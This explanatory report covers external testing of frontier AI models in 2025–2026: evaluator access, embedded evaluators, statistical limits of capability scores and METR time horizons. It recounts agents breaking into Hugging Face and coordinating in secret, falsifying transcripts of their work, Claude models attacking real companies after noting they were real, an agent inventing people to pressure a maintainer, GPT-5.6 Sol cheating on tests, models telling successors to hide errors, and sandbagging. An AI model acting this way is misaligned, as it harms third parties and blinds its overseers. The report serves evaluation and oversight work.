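Some of the 2026 cases lasted longer. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A separate team investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. The team had two days on site and two later visits, six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent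 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Date | Testers and subject | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Outside evaluators: Claude Sonnet 4, before launch | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI: Claude Sonnet 4.5, before launch | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| 21 July to 11 August 2026 | METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring system | 3 weeks | Reuters |
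| Published August 2026 | METR and another non-profit: the Hugging Face break-in | 6 days on site | Mother Jones |
| 26 October to 13 November 2026 | SecureBio: GPT-6.2 Astra, before launch | 15 weekdays | SecureBio |

SecureBio came closest to the European minimum among the pre-launch tests listed here.

Extra time can change testers' conclusions. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the system was built, and then attacked the released version. In July 2025, it found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

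### What evaluators say they lacked

The team investigating the Hugging Face incident was short of people as well as time. It had so much material to review that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability it described as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team could still publish findings, but it was less sure that it hadn't missed anything important.

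Apollo Research objects mainly to how late outside testers get access. Until recently, they often tested a final checkpoint shortly before launch. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company before launch, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and testers cannot learn about those procedures through an interface to a checkpoint.

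Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026 and compared it with pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. OpenAI, which could watch the training itself, found that the model had begun to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester might catch such a habit by prompting the right checkpoint, but would have a much better chance with the training records.

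Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full transcripts of the developer's internal evaluations could help testers tell whether a model is honest or only behaves well when observed.

UK AISI said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get anything close to what a determined attacker could get from a model. It also said that its experts usually tried each attack scenario only once, because the work takes so much effort. This is a reason for caution when a report says that experts failed to get dangerous help, because they may have tried a particular approach only once.

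Testers can get more time if the test is separate from the launch. In February and March 2026, several companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies rather than particular models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release is coming.

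### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft and leaks. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and someone with access to its activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of it. A version with reduced safeguards would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. Even when an evaluator is honest, their notes on how to get around the filters would be useful to attackers.

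The same few organisations test models for several companies, so an evaluator could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR's embedded staff for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The company also needs staff to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people who know how to do this are busy. A longer test may delay the launch. The company may also keep changing the model during the test, leaving the testers with a version it no longer intends to release.

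Charnock and colleagues accept these concerns but think solutions from other industries would address most of them. Companies already give financial auditors temporary accounts, appoint one employee to deal with them and record which files they open. With secure computing, testers could study parts of a model without being able to copy it. The researchers conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to create significant security risks. That is a little optimistic, since AL2 includes log-probabilities, which they say can expose a model's architecture. Still, the developers' concerns about theft seem to justify having testers work on site more than they justify giving them only a week, because a tester who can't take a device out of the building in the first week can't do so in the fourth either.

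### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators could follow a model through its training and internal use, the kind of access Apollo had found missing.

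Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That makes Accenture an odd choice by the standard of an open letter in which a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

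The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when there is an important reason, after an internal review. It encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see what they see. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions.

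Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing its own three access tiers, unrelated to AL1 to AL3, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

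Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four organisations, and each has a particular task:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can see relevant code, training data and reasoning, and can question intermediate checkpoints.
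- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
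- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will do so during OpenAI's training runs. This looks like white-box access to a closed model, which Charnock and colleagues had not found anywhere in January. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the results, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, so Goodfire seems closer to a contractor than to an inspector.

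The four organisations receive things that ordinary pre-release testers lack, including source code and monitoring systems, depending on the task, but they have less access than employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Von Arx said only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

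thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The article also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during a collaboration with outsiders. They consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a personal dispute with the company, and Mother Jones, which makes similar criticisms, belongs to an organisation that is suing it. But the conditions they object to appear in the announcements of OpenAI and its assessors. OpenAI itself states in a footnote that METR's task is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed.

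OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

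## When a model under test acts outside the test environment

Testers remove many of a model's usual restraints to find out the most it can do. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models with restraints removed had attacked real organisations or people during a test.

### What the environment has to guarantee

All of these were tests of hacking ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which an agent has to capture a flag by exploiting a weakness in a program. An agent is a copy of a model working on its own with software tools. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off its usual filters and let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow. Anthropic's models also ran without filters but kept their safety training. UK AISI switched the filters off and gave the models open access to the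 internet.

When a model is tested without its usual safeguards, the test environment has to prevent harm instead. Testers normally use a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model can run programs without affecting anything outside. The sandbox must have no route to real systems, not even an indirect one through another service that is online. The targets must be invented, with names that don't belong to a real company. A log must record what the model does, and a person or a program should monitor it during the run, because reading it only afterwards can't prevent anything. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Someone also needs the means and the authority to stop a run. Each of these precautions failed at least once in 2026.

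### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble at OpenAI to 12 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared service for other agents. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. Others found the notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't understand what the notes meant.

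On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought the shared service down. OpenAI repaired it, closed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day agents found another weakness and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. By then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

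About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of the METR and Redwood Research team that visited OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never appeared on the board, and some that did find it refused to take part. But in a test this large, even uncommon behaviour can involve hundreds of agents.

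Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

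The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, in case the scoring program read them. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. It probably didn't distort their overall understanding of events, but testers rely on these transcripts to learn what happened, so a model shouldn't be able to alter them.

An internal research prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Sol, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described on 23 July as recently released, played a smaller part.

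### Anthropic's models at a contractor

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

All six runs used an environment from Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run security tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. But it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

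In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It found the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it later persuaded itself that everything was simulated. The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company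 before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic's first search missed a January case in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. It had taken about seven months to notice the January case. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives had criticised the company for taking about three months to notice an incident from April.

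The Opus 4.6 checkpoint and the research model were unreleased at the time of their incidents. Anthropic says all four incidents happened in the kind of test it regularly runs before release, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may also have been unreleased.

OpenAI's models had a similar problem at the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI reported that Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident in its capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own findings two days earlier. Willison, in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a configuration mistake had let the models reach the public internet and that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. Because a few contractors test for several developers, one mistake in a test environment can affect the models of more than one company.

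### UK AISI's 122 runs

In the British test, by contrast, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and accounted for 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates aren't reliable because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

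In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several attempts had failed only narrowly, and because of people's caution rather than technical barriers.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for this test.

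Mythos 5 was available only by invitation at the time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Sol was already public, but ordinary customers couldn't use it with the filters off. AISI didn't name the other five models, so it's unclear whether any were unreleased.

### The set-up or the model?

The testers had made it easy for the models to act outside the test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that UK AISI hadn't told the agents what was off limits online. Anthropic's instructions put no limits on where to look for the flag. A mistake in some of AISI's prompts made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, and testers at OpenAI had given agents tasks that no model had ever solved. A model with a lot of time and an impossible task will try increasingly unlikely approaches,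 and some of those will be outside the test.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In July, Anthropic had described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends). Claude had been told there was no internet, so it arguably had reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise.

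Anthropic later withdrew part of that explanation. Its researchers edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from various points in the original run. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run, without the history, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that the company shouldn't have relied so heavily on the model's account of its beliefs.

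The same method produced a more encouraging result for Opus 4.7, which became much less likely to attack when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the internal research model, its newest, stopped on its own. But when the researchers reran the episode, that model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

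Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also judged, from the model's reasoning, that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring written reasoning. It calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved that system using lessons from this incident, so the next one could be harder to detect.

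### The pauses and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its search. The internal tests resumed after a brief pause. Outside testers of its unreleased models had to wait longer, but they had also resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and a few of those parts were still suspended at the end of August.

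OpenAI locked away the weights of the research prototype and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August because the company wanted to run smaller experiments first and collect more evidence that the models would behave. UK AISI ended its related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

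If a developer pauses testing but continues development, it knows less about its newest models. That is presumably why the tests resumed sooner than some of the training did. All three organisations restarted, or planned to, under stricter conditions.

| | Anthropic, for outside testers | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default, with exceptions agreed case by case | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored pages | Staff must justify each grant of access |
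| Before the test | Verify the isolation, have the model look for weaknesses in it under supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable | Regular automated attacks on its own research systems | Check that the task is correct and solvable in the intended way |
| During the test | A monitor alerts a person and ends any run that goes out of scope | Monitoring of the model's reasoning, with alerts to staff at any hour | A live monitor flags or blocks actions that are out of scope |

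Under Anthropic's rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the model still has a clear instruction, whereas a false claim that it has no access would give it a reason to dismiss every sign that it has reached something real.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This would probably have stopped the June run, but it may still be too slow for some incidents, since Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems in about an hour. Anthropic's new internal monitor is meant to block a suspicious action before it takes effect.

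### Realism against containment

AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A model that can't download a tool or look up a manual may do badly in a test and still be dangerous when a criminal uses it. The developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI had long considered the risk of allowing internet access acceptable, and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

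Realistic tests can also uncover behaviour that artificial ones miss. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't shown that its models might behave this badly. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic built a simulation of it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do to a real company, which no sealed test can fully establish.

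The people these models attacked had never agreed to take part in a test. The developer runs the test because it doesn't yet know what the model can do, so it can't assure them that an open connection is safe. Testers also run these exercises thousands of times, so even rare misconduct has many chances to occur.

Internet access can also make the measurement worse. Some of OpenAI's agents used it to read the published paper and code behind ExploitGym and look for ways to cheat. A high score obtained this way would be weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure.

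A more realistic simulation needs more reliable isolation, because it gives the model fewer ways to tell a fictional company from a real one. If the isolation fails, as it did at Irregular, the model may attack a real company without realizing it is real.

Testers could probably tighten controls and still keep much of the realism. UK AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but testers can provide approved tools without giving access to the whole internet. The institute was already using finer controls in all its other evaluations, and it ran its later test of GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks in simulation. Anthropic is open to tests that need the internet, but first wants to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Settling that first seems right, though some realistic tests will have to wait until the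 monitors are good enough.

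## What a short test can and cannot show

Testers usually treat a model's score as a lower bound on its ability, because an unclear prompt, a missing tool or a run that ended too early can make a model fail at something it could do. A smaller number of testing mistakes raise the score instead, and a model that cheats can make its score almost meaningless.

### How elicitation raises a score

Elicitation can start with small changes, such as rewording the prompt or adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the model's output is. Testers can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, or build a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools, returns their results and helps it recover from errors.

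A good scaffold can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI compared agents on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. Scaffolds made the most difference in late 2024, when the best ones raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap later seemed to narrow, though possibly only because models were approaching the highest score the benchmark allows.

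Models also do better with more computing power. Most tests limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it was close to a solution. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with far higher token limits than usual. The models could replace earlier parts of their work with a summary when they ran short of memory, and could submit up to 999 answers to a problem.

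On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, although the researchers used only 12 of its problems. The extra tokens barely helped on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems that testers already run with large budgets, or on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. So a tester can't correct for a small budget by adding ten points to every old score.

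Repeated attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks, by a factor of 1.11 to 1.71. Some of this gain means less than it seems to, because the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told after each answer whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Someone asking a medical question usually has nobody to tell them which of the model's twelve answers is right, whereas a hacker can see whether a break-in worked. Allowing unlimited attempts is therefore fairer in a test of hacking than in a test of medical advice.

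A small token budget also makes a model look less capable than it is, especially on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Long tasks therefore reach the limit first, and these are often the ones that testers worry about most. AISI estimated the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that one recent model could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, with no change to the model, raised the estimate from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

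Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers adjust their prompts and scaffold until the model does well on certain tasks, and report the score on those tasks, the score partly reflects those adjustments. The UK AI Security Institute avoids this by using one set of tasks for elicitation and a separate set for the test, which is standard practice in machine learning.

### Three successes in ten attempts

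AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, as reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

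AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, apparently double the earlier success rate. But ten attempts are very few, and a model with a fixed chance of success will do better in some sets of ten than in others.

For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so the checkpoints could easily have had the same success rate.

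Fisher's exact test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally good checkpoints. The 9 successes can fall among the 20 runs in 167,960 ways, and in 62,120 of these, one checkpoint gets three or fewer and the other gets six or more. Dividing the second number by the first gives a p-value of about 0.37, or 37%. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

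These 20 runs can't show whether the checkpoints were equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a significant result. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, which is probably why AISI stopped at ten per checkpoint.

Other evidence also suggests that the later checkpoint was better. In Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which represents an industrial control system, the earlier checkpoint never succeeded and the later one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This difference alone wouldn't be statistically significant either, even if the earlier checkpoint had also had ten attempts (p would be about 0.21). But both results favor the later checkpoint, and AISI described its hacking results as stronger overall. It was probably better, but the doubling is not a reliable measure of the improvement.

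The three successes show that Mythos Preview could take over this network from start to finish. They are weaker evidence of what it could do to a real company, because AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The model also was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

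The result of a test also depends on its token budget. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models on the two networks, finds that performance rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of computing power, with no plateau. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the later one levelled off before that, at an average number of steps that was high but below the total. Extra tokens alone might therefore not have helped it much.

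### METR's time horizon

A success rate on one network is hard to compare with a success rate on a set of maths problems. METR's time horizon is an attempt to put models on a common scale, based on how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or computer security. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR records each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the formula:

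p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR knows t, observes the successes and failures, and finds the values of h and β that best match them. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

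OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the original study. Models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With these values, the formula gives o3 an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and about a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task. A model can therefore fail some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones.

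A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. People often misread it as the time the model can work without supervision, but the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies a lot between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

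The people METR times are also newcomers to the task. When METR tested models on problems from its own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the staff who maintained the software. A two-hour horizon measured against contractors could therefore correspond to less than half an hour of work for an experienced employee.

The horizon also depends heavily on the subject. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) added that the human times are also uncertain. One way of correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

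### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different time horizons from the same runs, because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

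| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. The longest tasks mostly determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%, and leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of them. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, but nobody knows that because it didn't finish trying. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for software skills it may not have, although finding a hole in a test environment is a worrying skill in its own right.

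METR (2026) didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. They seem reasonable, but they were less independent than a measurement by METR would have been.

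METR points out that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Two testers using different prompts could therefore get different horizons for the same checkpoint.

### Models outgrow the tasks

Even an honest model can be hard to measure if it is good enough. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, METR can tell only very roughly, or not at all, where its success rate begins to fall. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks in early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, but with an interval that wide, the jump could have been partly due to chance.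 In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

AISI ran into the same problem with its hacking tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit this low because otherwise success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Results with high token limits are therefore better for judging how dangerous a new model is, and the low-limit horizon is useful only for following the trend.

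Testers can write longer tasks, but these are slow and expensive to prepare. Several experts must each spend a week on a week-long task to establish how long it takes. AISI already has only a few measurements of how long people take on its six longest tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on tests of public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting.

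The models did much worse at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can check whether a program works, so tasks like programming are easy to train models on and easy to score. Most test sets are therefore probably filled with tasks that models are unusually good at.

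Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time horizon suggests, and that the gap is growing. This is compatible with treating scores as lower bounds, because a score can understate what a model could do on the kind of task tested and still overstate how useful the model is in an ordinary office. For a test of dangerous abilities, understating is usually the worse error, since an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model.

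### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model is trying. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then act differently. Recognition alone can spoil a test of how the model tends to behave. A test of ability is more robust, because its result is still valid unless the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging.

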